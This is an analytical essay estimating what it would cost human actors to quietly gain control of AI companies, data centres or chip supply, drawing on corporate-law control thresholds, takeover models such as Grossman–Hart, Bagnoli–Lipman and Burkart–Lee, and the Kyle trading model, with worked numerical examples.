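# The Cost of Quietly Buying Control of AI Companies and Computing Power

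## What counts as a controlling share, and how its cost is measured

Some researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that a handful of people could end up making every important decision about the future. Rose Hadshar explains this concern in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile published by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. She argues that if AI systems can do most human work, whoever controls the best ones will no longer need many people's cooperation to carry out a plan. Such a group might use an AI workforce to seize an existing institution, grow so rich that institutions stop mattering, or make it hard for everyone else to understand what is happening, and each of these would make the others easier. In her hypothetical scenario, two AI companies propose a merger that would give them 60% of the computing power behind American AI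 systems.

Tom Davidson examines the economic route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He mainly argues that if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a country with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest of the world. He judges it plausible but unlikely that one company could do the same. The company would first have to lead in AI, and might secure that lead by "buying up the vast majority of AI compute". It would then need more factories and machines than the rest of the world combined.

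Davidson puts a price on the factories and machines but not on the chips, and Hadshar gives no price for her merger. The world's stock of productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, so even $1 trillion a year would not buy a majority of it. The company would have to build machines that copy themselves. If it started with $1 trillion of them and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* lists twelve priority areas, and the price of buying control is not among them. Hadshar and Davidson can show that the danger is conceivable without knowing that price, but it is needed to judge how likely the danger is, because a purchase that a few dozen billionaires could afford is a different danger from one that would strain a large government.

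### Shares, boards and data centres

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally carries a claim on the profits and a vote at shareholder meetings, though companies can also issue shares with many votes or none. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, a board of directors is responsible for running the business and decides by majority vote. Shareholders influence the company mainly by voting on who sits on the board. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove directors without giving a reason, unless the company staggers its directors' terms. Someone who wants to direct a company therefore needs enough votes to choose the board, or some other power over its members.

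A buyer can acquire shares gradually on a stock exchange, negotiate with a large holder, or make a tender offer. A tender offer is an offer to all shareholders to buy their shares at a stated price before a deadline, usually on condition that enough of them accept. It is public from the first day, while purchases on an exchange can stay anonymous until the buyer's stake reaches the size at which the law requires a report.

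An AI data centre is a building that houses specialised chips and the power, cooling and networking equipment they need. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes a supply chain in which chipmakers depend on specialised suppliers, data-centre operators install the chips in racks, and cloud providers sell access to AI developers. Developers often own little of this. According to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026), when Anthropic or OpenAI signs a deal for computing power, it buys reserved chip capacity, bandwidth and storage, but no real estate.

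### Owning, using and directing

An actor could acquire computing power, votes in AI companies, or the capital and supply contracts that both depend on. In each case, the owner, the user and the person who can give orders may be three different people.

When a pension fund holds shares, the saver gets the gains, but the fund's manager usually casts the votes. The name on the share register may also belong to a stand-in. The European Commission's *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice* (2008), which explains when EU merger law applies, attributes control in such cases to whoever really has the power to exercise the rights. Lawyers call the person who really holds the votes or the gains the beneficial owner. Contracts can separate control from ownership even further. Ken Moelis, founder of an investment bank, held about 6.5% of its equity and 40% of its votes when it went public, and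 a separate agreement required his consent to eighteen kinds of board action, including mergers and lawsuits (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, *Contract Rights and Control*, 2025).

A cloud company may own AI chips while a developer runs its models on them. If the cloud company has leased out all its chips, it earns income from them but cannot use them itself until the leases end. The developer can use the chips in the meantime, but depends on the cloud company to supply more. A count of who owns the world's AI chips therefore doesn't show who could direct them in an emergency.

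In a typical investment fund, according to the Commission's notice, the firm that set up the fund controls the companies the fund buys, and the investors who supply the money do not. A fund manager can therefore direct far more money than he owns.

Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI, which Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), mix these forms of power. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion, more than anyone else, and had no right to a seat on OpenAI's board. But it had an exclusive licence to much of OpenAI's technology, and until January 2025 it was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power. British merger law recognises three grades of control: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control of that policy, and full legal control. The CMA put Microsoft at a "high level of material influence",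 one step short of de facto control, and acknowledged that no clear line separates the two.

The events of November 2023 fit that verdict. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning Microsoft, its largest investor. He returned four days later, and Microsoft's possible part in his return led the CMA to investigate. In the end, the CMA gave heavy weight to the fact that OpenAI had begun to get computing power elsewhere. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* quotes the regulator's reasoning that this may weaken Microsoft's ability to apply pressure through supply. Microsoft's leverage came partly from being hard to replace as a supplier, and it shrank even though no one sold any shares.

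### Why control seldom begins at half

A controlling share is a holding large enough to decide how a company or resource is used, whether or not it exceeds half. In listed companies it is usually less than half, most obviously because many shareholders don't vote.

Tae, Callan and Donowitz, in *Data and Insights on Corporate Governance Developments*, report that individual investors in American companies voted only 28% of their shares in the 2025 season, and institutions 76.6%. Institutions held 71% of shares and individuals 29%, according to Morrison (2025), in *Proxy Voting Statistics & Trends*. Weighting the two turnouts by ownership gives a turnout of about 62.5%. Suppose a buyer holds a fraction *b* of the shares and votes all of them, the other shares turn out at rate *t*, and a fraction *s* of those other voters side with the buyer. The buyer outvotes the opposition when

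*b* > *t* × (1 − *b*) × (1 − 2*s*)

If *t* is 62.5% and every other voter opposes the buyer, the buyer needs 38.5% of the shares. If a quarter of the other voters side with the buyer, 23.8% is enough.

These figures are probably too low for a fight over a famous AI company, because more shareholders would vote. Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings* gives an average quorum of 84%. This overstates active voting, because a quorum counts all shares represented at a meeting, including those that brokers vote on routine business without instructions from their clients. Using 84% as the turnout would raise the two thresholds to about 46% and 30%, still below half.

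Courts and regulators have arrived at similar numbers in actual disputes. The Global Legal Post's *European Union* cites a European case in which a 23.93% stake gave decisive influence because the other shareholders were scattered and rarely came to meetings. *What History Tells Us About Non-Majority Control* (2026), by the Delaware judge J. Travis Laster on CLS Blue Sky Blog, reviews a century of US rulings. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, writing in 1932 after John D. Rockefeller Jr.'s fight for votes at Standard Oil of Indiana, thought a shareholder probably needed at least 15% to control a company against its managers, and that 20% was a safer presumption. A shareholder who also holds the top management posts can control a company with less. In the 1930s a Delaware court found that Charles Guth controlled the company Loft with about 11% of its stock, because he was also its president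 and chairman. But after a trial in 1971, another court declined to find that the Marriott family controlled its company with 46%.

In 2025, Delaware's legislature adopted a firmer definition of a controlling stockholder, who must now have a majority of the votes, the right to name most of the directors, or at least a third of the votes together with managerial authority that amounts to majority power. The state's Supreme Court upheld the change, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of DGCL Amendments Adopted as SB 21*. Laster argues that courts had long considered practical influence from every source, and that rigid minimums are new. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon prefer predictable rules, but object that this one overlooks contracts that let a shareholder displace the board.

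Laster's approach is more useful for judging risk, because Delaware's definition only determines who owes a controller's duties to the other shareholders. A chief executive with 30% of the votes may have firm control of a company in practice and still fall outside that definition.

Where a decision needs two thirds of the votes, anyone with more than a third can block it, and EU law can treat a veto over the budget, the business plan or senior appointments as control. Some contracts also give investors control of the board. At the software company N-able, two investors could name six of the eight directors as long as each kept 20% of the shares. In 2024 a Delaware court struck down terms in both the Moelis and the N-able agreements, but that July the legislature amended the law to let companies grant shareholders such powers. A veto alone can only block decisions. That might be enough to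 halt the release of a model, but someone who wants a company's models to serve a private purpose needs control over the board or the people who run the company day to day.

Dependence on a supplier can also give that supplier control, as votes can. Under an earlier version of the Commission's notice, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, very important long-term supply contracts or credit can confer control in exceptional cases, when combined with structural links between the companies. Such dependence is easy to find in the AI supply chain. Only one foundry can make and package the leading AI chips, according to The Next Platform (2026), and only three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. Anyone who could direct that foundry would have a say over most advanced chips still to be made, but not over chips already in use.

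### The cost as a sum

The cost of a controlling share has several parts, and they behave differently enough to need separate estimates:

**Net cost = (market price + price impact + premium to holdouts + defences + concealment + expected penalties) − (resale value + earnings)**

The first bracket is the outlay, which is all the money spent to get the holding. Market price is what the shares or chips would have cost before the buying began. Price impact is the rise in price that the buyer's own purchases cause. A holdout is an owner who refuses or waits to sell in order to get a higher price. Defences are obstacles a company puts in a buyer's way, and overcoming them may take lawsuits, a contested election or extra shares. Concealment costs money because it involves fees and slows the buying. Expected penalties are the size of a fine or other sanction multiplied by the chance of incurring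 it.

Davidson's $400 trillion estimate covers only the first term. The later terms could be large if a buyer tries to buy most of anything.

A hypothetical example shows why the second bracket matters. A company has a billion shares at $100 each. A buyer acquires 30% of them and sells them two years later.

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Market price: 300 million shares at $100 | 30.0 |
| Price impact: 5% on average | 1.5 |
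| Premium to holdouts: $20 extra on 50 million shares | 1.0 |
| Defences | 0.2 |
| Concealment | 0.1 |
| Expected penalties: a 10% chance of losing $2 billion | 0.2 |
| **Outlay** | **33.0** |
| Resale at $100, less 3% because a large sale lowers the price | −29.1 |
| Dividends: $1 a share each year | −0.6 |
| **Net cost** | **3.3** |

Two years of control cost a tenth of the outlay. Interest at 5% on the whole outlay would add $3.3 billion, doubling the net cost. The net cost also depends heavily on the share price. Without interest, it would be about $12 billion if the price fell by 30% before the sale, while a 15% rise would give the buyer a profit of about $1 billion.

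The $33 billion outlay limits who could attempt such a purchase, while the net cost affects who would want to. Economists call the gains that a controller does not share with other owners private benefits of control. For the people Hadshar worries about, the main such benefit is power itself. A buyer who values that power at more than $3.3 billion would go ahead, provided someone will lend the rest of the outlay. But the $3.3 billion figure assumes that the company keeps roughly the same value under the buyer's control. If the buyer used it in a way that drove away customers or staff, or lost regulators' goodwill, the stake would resell for less and the net cost would be higher.

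Someone who buys chips to gain power recovers much less of the purchase price than someone who buys shares. Chips lose resale value as faster generations arrive, so most of what an owner gets back comes from renting them out, and an owner who keeps them for private use gives up that income.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different terms. Stock-market values and inventories of AI chips give the market price. Economic models of trading, and share-price studies of stakes that buyers built before announcing a bid, help estimate price impact. Takeover models, laboratory experiments on bargaining and records of land purchases show what holdouts can extract, and share-price studies record the premiums that buyers finally paid. Company charters set out the defences. Changes in disclosure law, and the histories of buyers who hid their holdings, help estimate the cost of concealment and the size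 of penalties. Detection studies address how likely buyers are to get caught, and how soon. Resale value has the thinnest evidence, mostly the prices at which large blocks of shares and used chips have sold.

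## Takeover models: when sellers hold out and when they sell cheaply

Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, showed that a takeover of a badly run company can fail when it has many small shareholders, because they would rather keep their shares and enjoy the gain themselves. Economists had long thought that such a company would sooner or later attract a buyer, who would pay a little more than the market price, run the company better and keep the gain. The result suggests that control is expensive for buyers who would make the shares more valuable. A buyer who wants control for the sake of power may leave the share price unchanged or make it collapse, and in the models such a buyer can sometimes pay surprisingly little.

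### Why small shareholders hold out

Suppose a company has a billion shares priced at $100 each. A buyer who can run it better would raise the value of each share to $130, and everyone knows this. The buyer needs half the shares and makes a tender offer at $115. Lawyers, bankers and filings cost $1 billion.

A shareholder with a hundred shares knows that her decision will not determine whether the bid succeeds. If it succeeds, each share she keeps will be worth $130, and she would get only $115 for selling it, so she keeps them all. Every other small holder reasons the same way, so the buyer gets too few shares at any price below $130. At $130 the holders are willing to sell, but the buyer makes nothing on the shares and loses the $1 billion the bid cost. A buyer who foresees this never bids. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

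Free-riding pulls the price towards $130 but does not rule out every lower bid. *The Foundations of Freezeout Laws in Takeovers* (Amihud, Kahan and Sundaram, 2003) proves that no bid below $130 can be certain to succeed. However, an offer to buy every share at $115 cannot be certain to fail either, because an owner who was sure it would fail would rather take $115 than keep a share worth $100. *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* develops the same objection to Grossman and Hart, who considered only bids whose outcome everyone can predict. Without that restriction, a lower bid sometimes succeeds.

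The price that holdouts demand depends on what a share will be worth to an ordinary owner, not on what control is worth to the buyer. Grossman and Hart (1987), in *One Share/One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control*, separate these two values and find that a buyer who pays the full $130 still keeps all the private benefits of control. Free-riding, which stops a buyer who wants only money, is therefore much less of an obstacle to one who wants power. If power over the company is worth $5 billion to the buyer, for example, the purchase leaves a gain of $4 billion after costs.

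### Early stakes and forced sales

A bid can be profitable if the buyer already owns some of the shares. *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1986) showed that a large minority shareholder partly solves the free-rider problem. Suppose the buyer first acquires 5% of the company on the exchange at $100 a share, a stake economists call a toehold. The buyer then offers $130 a share for the rest and breaks even on those shares, but the toehold gains $30 a share, or $1.5 billion. The bid costs $1 billion, so the buyer makes $0.5 billion. Any toehold above 3.3% would cover the cost.

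This assumes that owners know how much the buyer would add. Alexandre, At and Refait-Alexandre (2023), in *Strategic Toeholds in Takeovers*, drop that assumption. Owners in their model know only the range of possible gains, and they demand the average gain among all the buyers who would find it worth bidding. The lowest premium that succeeds is

*P* = (*X* + *K*) / (1 + *a*)

where *X* is the largest gain per share that any buyer could bring, *K* is the cost per share of the bid and of building the toehold, and *a* is the toehold. If gains anywhere from $0 to $30 are equally likely and *K* is $1, a buyer with a 5% toehold has to pay a premium of $29.52. Only buyers who would add more than $29.05 can afford that, about 3% of them. A 10% toehold lowers the premium to $28.18 and lets in about 12%. Small toeholds therefore do less than the simple example suggests, and Alexandre and colleagues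 find that buyers should usually acquire more than the bare minimum. What limits them is the toehold's own cost, including the price rise as other traders notice the buying.

Another remedy makes holding out less attractive. Grossman and Hart proposed in 1980 that a company's charter should let a successful buyer take a fixed amount from the company at the expense of owners who did not sell. If the buyer may take $20 a share, a remaining share is worth $110, and a bid of $110 succeeds. Amihud and colleagues object that such dilution breaks American law, and that a buyer could use it to push through a takeover that destroys value. They favour a forced buyout, in which anyone who kept shares after a successful bid must sell them to the buyer at the bid price or the earlier market price, whichever is higher. Nobody can then get $130 by waiting, so a bid of $100 is enough and the buyer keeps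 almost all of the $30 billion gain. They consider American practice close to this rule.

Burkart and Lee (2019), in *Activism and Takeovers*, doubt that forced buyouts help the buyer. In their model, owners who expect a buyout keep their shares, which forces the buyer to raise the first bid. Courts can also block or amend a buyout they find unfair to minority shareholders. The cost of control depends a good deal on how courts set the buyout price. Owners gain little by holding out if that price stays close to the bid, but the free-rider problem returns if courts award them a share of the later gains.

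### When a seller knows the sale may decide the outcome

This argument assumes that each small shareholder believes her hundred shares won't affect whether the bid succeeds. Bagnoli and Lipman (1985) point out in *Successful Takeovers without Exclusion* that when a company has a finite number of owners, some of their decisions must affect the outcome. Suppose ten investors hold 10% each and the buyer, who needs six of them, offers $105 a share. If exactly six plan to sell, each of the six knows that pulling out would make the bid fail and leave her with shares worth $100, so she takes the $105. The four who keep their shares end up with $130 a share and have no reason to sell. The buyer gains $25 on each of 600 million shares, or $15 billion before costs.

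Nothing in the model determines which six investors sell, and each would rather be one of the four who keep their shares. If they cannot agree on who sells, each may in effect sell with some probability. Bagnoli and Lipman show that the buyer's expected profit is then the gain per share, times the number of shares needed, times the probability that investors sell exactly that number. In the example, the buyer's best offer is about $114.50 a share, which succeeds 63% of the time and brings an expected profit of $4.5 billion before costs. If a thousand equal investors owned the same company, the expected profit would be about $380 million, and with a million investors about $12 million, because a single sale would almost never decide the outcome. So the free-rider problem grows gradually as ownership spreads.

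The buyer does better still with an offer that lapses unless every investor sells. If the offer is just above $100, everyone sells because any refusal would end the deal, and the buyer takes nearly the whole gain. But the threat to walk away is hard to believe, because a buyer who received 90% of the shares and needed only just over half would be tempted to go ahead anyway. An investor who suspects this will hold out for $130.

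Holmstrom and Nalebuff (1992), in *To The Raider Goes The Surplus?*, also find that a buyer may capture a significant part of the gain when shareholdings are large and unequal. They attribute the 1980 result to its assumption that every owner has an equal, indivisible holding. Dekel and Wolinsky (2012), in *Buying Shares and/or Votes for Corporate Control*, say it makes sense to model sellers as pivotal when a few investors hold large blocks, and to ignore that possibility when many small investors hold the shares.

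### Influence without a majority

A shareholder can also keep a minority stake and campaign to change how the company operates, which investors call activism. Burkart and Lee compare this with a takeover, using the example of an investor who owns 10% of a company and can raise its value from 0 to 100 at a private cost of 8. If she bids for a majority, she has to pay what the extra shares will be worth after the improvement, so she profits only on her original 10% and ends up with 10 − 8 = 2. She also ends up with 2 if she succeeds as an activist.

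The results differ when she can choose how much work to put in. Suppose she could raise the value to 100 at a cost of 7, or to 200 at a cost of 20. As a majority owner, she would choose 200, because she would receive at least half of the extra 100 for an extra cost of 13. The sellers foresee this and demand a price based on 200, so she gains only on the 10% she already held and earns 20 − 20 = 0. As an activist with 10%, she would receive only 10 of the extra 100, so she stops at 100 and earns 10 − 7 = 3.

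Activist campaigns also cost much less than buying a majority of the shares. Burkart and Lee cite an average cost of $10.5 million across 1,492 campaigns between 2000 and 2007. In another sample, though, nearly half of the campaigns with clear aims failed. An activist has to win over other shareholders, usually by promising them a higher share price. Someone who wanted an AI company to serve a private purpose would have to hide that purpose or find allies who shared it.

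### When the buyer would lower the value

Suppose a share worth $100 today would be worth $80 under the buyer, who plans to use the company's staff and computers for other purposes. The buyer offers $85 for every share. An owner who expects the bid to fail keeps her shares, because they are worth $100. An owner who expects it to succeed sells, because $85 is better than $80. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so a bid below the market price may win if enough owners fear being stuck in the minority. The legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk analysed this distortion of shareholders' choices in *The Pressure to Tender* (1987). In an extreme example from Grossman and Hart, a company worth 100 would be worth only 3 under the buyer, and all the shareholders sell at 5 because they expect the others to sell.

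Grossman and Hart think a rescuer would usually prevent this. An investor with a small stake to protect could offer $100 for every share. Owners would prefer that to $85, the rescuer would lose nothing, and the raid would fail. But the rescuer would have to raise $100 billion at short notice. For the most valuable AI companies, the sum would be several times larger, and few investors could raise that much.

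A vote would protect the owners more reliably. Bebchuk (2002), in *The Case Against Board Veto in Corporate Takeovers*, would require a hostile bidder to win a shareholder vote. When owners vote on the $85 bid, they compare it with the $100 they have now, and nobody has to sell out of fear. A binding vote could also solve the opposite problem, because no owner could free-ride on a good bid by staying out of it. Bebchuk and Hart (2001), in *Takeover bids vs. Proxy Fights in Contests for Corporate Control*, study offers that combine a bid with a vote. But Burkart and Lee note that in practice a bidder cannot put a merger to shareholders without going through the board.

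Even a rescuer with unlimited funds cannot stop a bid of just over $100 a share for only half the shares. The rescuer gets no private benefit from control, so it will not pay more than $100. Every owner therefore offers her shares to the buyer, who accepts half of each owner's shares. Each owner ends up with an average of $90 a share, while an owner who refused would have only $80. The buyer spends $50 billion on shares that are worth $40 billion afterwards, so it goes ahead if power is worth more to it than the net cost of $10 billion.

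Grossman and Hart turn this into a general rule:

**Net cost = *S* × (company's value before − company's value after)**

Here *S* is the smallest share of the company's profits that a buyer must purchase to collect enough votes. Under one share, one vote, with a majority needed, *S* is one half. Dual-class shares can make it much smaller. For a company that falls from $100 billion to $80 billion, the rule gives:

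| Share structure | *S* | Outlay ($ billion) | Net cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share, one vote | 50% | 50 | 10 |
| Voting shares carry half the profits | 25% | 25 | 5 |
| Voting shares carry 1% of the profits | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If low turnout let a buyer win with 38.5% of the votes, the net cost in the first row would drop to $7.7 billion.

Companies with dual-class shares are usually harder targets than this table suggests, because insiders hold the votes. Grossman and Hart cite a survey of 78 listed companies with unequal votes. In most of those that departed from one share, one vote, insiders could block any change of control. The bottom row matters more if a founder agrees to sell or has a private purpose. A founder who controls a company while entitled to only 0.5% of its profits would bear $0.1 billion of a $20 billion loss.

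The record of past takeovers is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence about a buyer who wants power, because most past buyers wanted money. Grossman and Hart, citing American data from 1985, describe takeover offers that reduce a company's value as "virtually nonexistent". Most offers are for all the shares, which would double the net cost in the first row to $20 billion. Minority shareholders can also sue a controller who enriches himself at their expense, but it may be harder to sue him for redirecting an AI company's models than for overpaying himself, because the damage is harder to find in the accounts.

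Financing is probably a stronger barrier. In Alexandre and colleagues' model, investors lend against what the company will be worth under the buyer. A buyer whose plans would lower that value can borrow less and has to pay more of the cost in cash, unless the lenders misunderstand the plans.

### Buying votes without the shares

If a vote carried no claim to profits, *S* would be zero. Grossman and Hart observe that when only one party wants control, an owner would sell such a vote at any positive price. Her vote will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she loses nothing by selling it, even though the owners together lose control of the company.

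Dekel and Wolinsky study what happens when the present managers can also bid for votes. Suppose the company is worth $100 billion under these managers, who value control at $2 billion. It would be worth only $60 billion under a rival, who values control at $10 billion. If votes can be sold only with shares, the managers win, because the company's value plus the value of control is $102 billion under them and $70 billion under the rival.

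If the rival can buy votes separately from shares, it can win control by offering slightly more than $4 a vote. The managers need only half of the billion votes to stay in charge, so they can pay at most $4 a vote without spending more than their $2 billion benefit. The owners sell their votes to the rival and keep their shares. Each share falls in value from $100 to $60, and the owner receives about $4 in cash for its vote. In total, the rival pays about $4 billion for control, and the owners lose about $36 billion.

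The price in this example depends on how much the managers value control, and hardly at all on the damage to the owners. Votes would cost more if another contender badly wanted control. At an AI company, that contender might be a founder determined to stay in charge, or another company that depends on the AI company's models.

Grossman and Hart wrote in 1987 that an open market in votes appeared to be illegal. Dekel and Wolinsky cite research on indirect ways to buy votes, such as borrowing shares, or holding shares while using derivatives to shed most of the financial risk. In *Signalling to dispersed shareholders and corporate control* (2015), Burkart and Lee argue that separating votes from profits can also serve a good purpose. A bidder who would improve the company only modestly may struggle to convince shareholders of that. If she sells call options, she gives up the gains from any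 large rise in the share price, so shareholders have reason to believe her and accept a lower price. Other shareholders who see only that a large holder has hedged may find it hard to tell which purpose the hedge serves.

Votes may matter a lot even when their market price is low. In *The Voting Premium*, Levit, Malenko and Maug (2026) argue that standard measures often misstate the value of voting rights. In their model, the premium on voting shares can be negative because small shareholders free-ride on the trades of a large one.

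### Assets that are useful only together

A buyer who wants working data centres rather than shares needs land, electricity, chips and network connections, and each is of little use without the others. The owner of a part the buyer cannot do without therefore has a stronger bargaining position than any small shareholder.

Grossman and Hart analyze a version of this problem with shares. A company worth 100 would be worth 200 under a buyer, who would also get a private benefit of 20. Its charter requires 70% of the votes for a change of control. Owners would keep their shares and free-ride if the bid valued the company at less than 200, so the buyer pays 140 for 70% of the shares. A second investor then buys the other 30% and threatens to block the change. If the two split the total gain of 120 equally, the buyer gets 60 plus the shares' old value of 70, which is 10 less than the buyer paid.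 A buyer who expects this never bids. Under simple majority rule, the buyer could keep the blocker away by paying just over 110 for half the shares, which values the company at just over 220, and would still gain almost 10.

The holdout problem gets worse as the number of indispensable owners rises. Suppose five owners each have an asset worth $10 billion by itself, and the five assets are worth $100 billion together, so combining them creates a surplus of $50 billion. The buyer deals with one owner at a time, can resell any asset for $10 billion if the plan fails, and splits whatever gain remains equally with each seller. The last seller takes half the surplus, $25 billion on top of her asset's own value. The fourth seller and the buyer expect this, so they have only $25 billion to divide between them. Repeating this reasoning back to the first seller leaves the buyer with about $1.6 billion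 of the $50 billion, and the plan would lose money if arranging the deals cost more than that. Every owner wants to sell last, which also causes delay. If the last owner can make a final demand that the buyer believes, she can ask for the entire surplus.

The buyer can respond with contracts that take effect only if all five owners sign, so that nobody is last. An equal split of the surplus among the six parties would leave the buyer $8.3 billion. A buyer who could credibly make a final offer would keep nearly all of the surplus, as with the all-or-nothing bid for shares. The buyer's gain from the same five assets can therefore range from almost nothing to almost $50 billion, depending on who can credibly refuse to bargain further. Secrecy helps the buyer because an owner who does not know that the others have sold cannot demand more for being last.

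Holdouts are mostly not a problem for a buyer of chips, because one H100 can do much the same work as another. If one owner refuses to sell, the buyer can try the next. Holdouts have more power where substitutes are scarce, as with a large grid connection, the foundry that makes the leading chips, or the three companies that supply those chips' memory. If a few companies owned most of the world's chips, a buyer would have to deal with some of them to get a majority, and they would bargain much like the large shareholders in Bagnoli and Lipman's model.

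### Which assumptions hold for AI companies

Grossman and Hart exclude closely held companies from their analysis of voting rights because the owners of such companies negotiate their own agreements about control. Their analysis therefore leaves out private AI developers in which founders, staff and a few big investors hold most of the shares. These shareholders would know that their own decisions affect whether a takeover succeeds, so free-riding would raise the price less.

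Concentrated ownership also makes it harder to buy control for almost nothing. Suppose five investors each own 20% of a $100 billion company, and a buyer who would reduce its value to $80 billion wants the votes of three of them. If an investor's vote would decide the outcome, selling it would lose her $4 billion on her shares, so she would ask for at least that much. Three such votes would cost at least $12 billion. The buyer could still get the votes cheaply if each investor expected the other four to sell, because her own vote would then not affect the outcome. But five investors can easily talk to one another and agree not to sell.

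In the models, ordinary shareholders care only about what their shares will bring them. Some large holders of AI companies have other interests, as Microsoft did at OpenAI. An owner that is also a supplier could demand a high premium, because it would consider lost business as well as a lower share price and might want more control itself. It might also accept a low price for its shares in return for a supply contract, in which case the buyer would have paid more than the share price.

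Listed chipmakers and cloud companies fit the models better because they have many small shareholders. But institutions own most American shares, and some hold enough of a company to know that their choice could affect the outcome. Free-riding and the pressure to tender should therefore both be weaker than in a company with only tiny shareholders.

The models fit least well where they assume that owners know how a buyer would change the company's value, or at least know the range of possibilities. Estimates of an AI company's future value vary so widely that an owner may not know whether to hold out for $130 or get out at $85. She may also not know that she faces this choice. Buyers in these models win control through public offers, but someone can also buy shares anonymously on an exchange, from owners who don't know that control is at stake. Those owners sell at the market price, as long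 as the buying doesn't drive it up.

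## Trading models: how much can be bought before the price gives the buyer away

Anonymous buying drives up a share price less when it blends in with other people's trading. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models this effect, and later theories of hidden stakes build on it. In the model, an informed buyer can usually buy some shares at a profit, but the number depends on how much other people trade for unrelated reasons.

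### Hiding among other orders

The model has three kinds of trader. The first is a buyer who knows what a share will be worth, for instance because she is secretly planning a takeover. The second kind, called noise traders, buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. A fund that sells shares to pay pensions is one example. The third kind are dealers, who take the other side of every order. They see total purchases minus total sales, but not who placed which order.

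The buyer and the noise traders place their orders first. The dealers then set the price at their best estimate of the share's value, given the combined orders. If purchases exceed sales, the dealers raise the price because an informed buyer may be the reason.

The buyer knows that each extra share she orders makes all her shares dearer. Her expected profit is largest if she stops when her own orders have moved the price halfway to the true value. The dealers expect this and choose the price response that makes their estimates right on average. Only one response fits both sides:

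**Price impact = *U* / (2 × *N*)**

Here *U* is the dealers' uncertainty about the value of a share, and *N* is the typical size of the noise traders' net orders (both are standard deviations). If *G* is the gap between the true value and the starting price, then

**Buyer's order = *G* × *N* / *U***

**Expected profit = *G*² × *N* / (2 × *U*)**

The company in the takeover examples has a billion shares priced at $100 that will be worth $130 each under the buyer. If 100 trading days count as one round of trading, with *U* at $20 and *N* at 10 million shares, every million shares of net orders raises the price by $1. The buyer orders 15 million shares, or 1.5% of the company, at an expected price of $115, and expects to gain $225 million.

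The table shows how this changes with the amount of noise trading.

| Noise traders' net orders (million shares) | Price rise per million shares ordered | Buyer's order (% of company) | Expected profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0.50 | 3.0 | 450 |
| 10 | $1 | 1.5 | 225 |
| 1 | $10 | 0.15 | 22.5 |
| 0.1 | $100 | 0.015 | 2.25 |

The expected price is $115 in every row. More noise trading lets the buyer get more shares for the same rise in price, so someone who watches only the price can't tell a 3% purchase from one of 0.015%. A $15 rise also doesn't prove that anyone is accumulating shares, because noise traders' orders alone typically move the price up or down by $10.

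The buyer purchases less when the company's value is more uncertain. If *U* were $40 instead of $20, the dealers would react twice as strongly to each order, and the buyer would halve her purchase. This matters for AI companies because their future value is hard to estimate, but their shares may also attract a lot of noise trading, which has the opposite effect.

Kyle also solves the case in which trading is continuous and the buyer can split her order into tiny parcels. Her expected profit, averaged over everything she might have learned about the value, is then twice what it is in a single round, or $200 million instead of $100 million in the example. But the price reaches the full $130 by the end, whereas in a single round it reflects only half of her information. Although her trades on any given day are small compared with the noise traders', they eventually move the price because they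 tend to go in the same direction day after day.

### A buyer who wants the shares anyway

The buyer in this model stops at 1.5% because buying more would reduce her profit. Someone who wants power might keep buying. If the dealers kept responding in the same way, an order for 5% of the company would raise the share price by $50, and the buyer would pay $7.5 billion for shares that were worth $5 billion before the order. The extra $2.5 billion is the price impact, which grows with the square of the stake, so doubling the stake would quadruple it.

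The dealers would also misread such a buyer, because they treat heavy buying as a sign that the shares are worth more, even if her plans would make them worth less. She would therefore overpay, and other investors would take the rising price as good news about the company.

The $2.5 billion is only a rough guide, because dealers who knew that some buyers had other motives would respond less strongly to heavy buying. *When Large Traders Create Noise* studies markets in which large investors trade partly for reasons unrelated to value. The more aggressively they trade, the less informative the price becomes. Other investors then worry less about dealing with someone better informed and trade more willingly, which encourages the large investors to trade even more aggressively. If buyers with private motives were common, each of them could probably buy more cheaply than the basic model implies.

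### From a hidden stake to a takeover

A toehold can make a takeover profitable despite the free-rider problem, as long as the buyer gets it cheaply. According to *Takeovers* (Burkart and Panunzi, 2008), Kyle and Vila showed in 1991 that noise trading lets a bidder buy this first stake at favourable prices, which makes the takeover profitable.

In the running example, a bid that costs $1 billion breaks even with a toehold of 3.3% if the buyer can get all of it at $100 a share. But her buying raises the price by $1 per million shares, so the most she can expect to gain on a toehold is $225 million, and she doesn't bid. If there were five times as much noise trading, the price impact would fall to $0.20 per million shares. She could then buy 7.5% of the company at an expected price of $115 and gain $1.125 billion, enough to cover the cost of the bid.

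People who sold to the bidder early lose the takeover premium. Burkart and Panunzi note that looser disclosure rules shift more of the gain from these sellers to the bidder. They also cite the risk of a failed bid as a reason for bidders to hold back, since a larger toehold would then lose more money.

The buyer needs secrecy only while acquiring its toehold, the stake it buys before making a public bid. After the bid, speculators called risk arbitrageurs buy shares, hoping to sell them to the bidder at a higher price. *Risk Arbitrage in Takeovers* (Cornelli and Li, 1999) reports that arbitrageurs have often ended up with 30% to 40% of a target's stock between them. Arbitrageurs hold larger stakes than ordinary shareholders and are more willing to sell, which weakens the free-rider problem.

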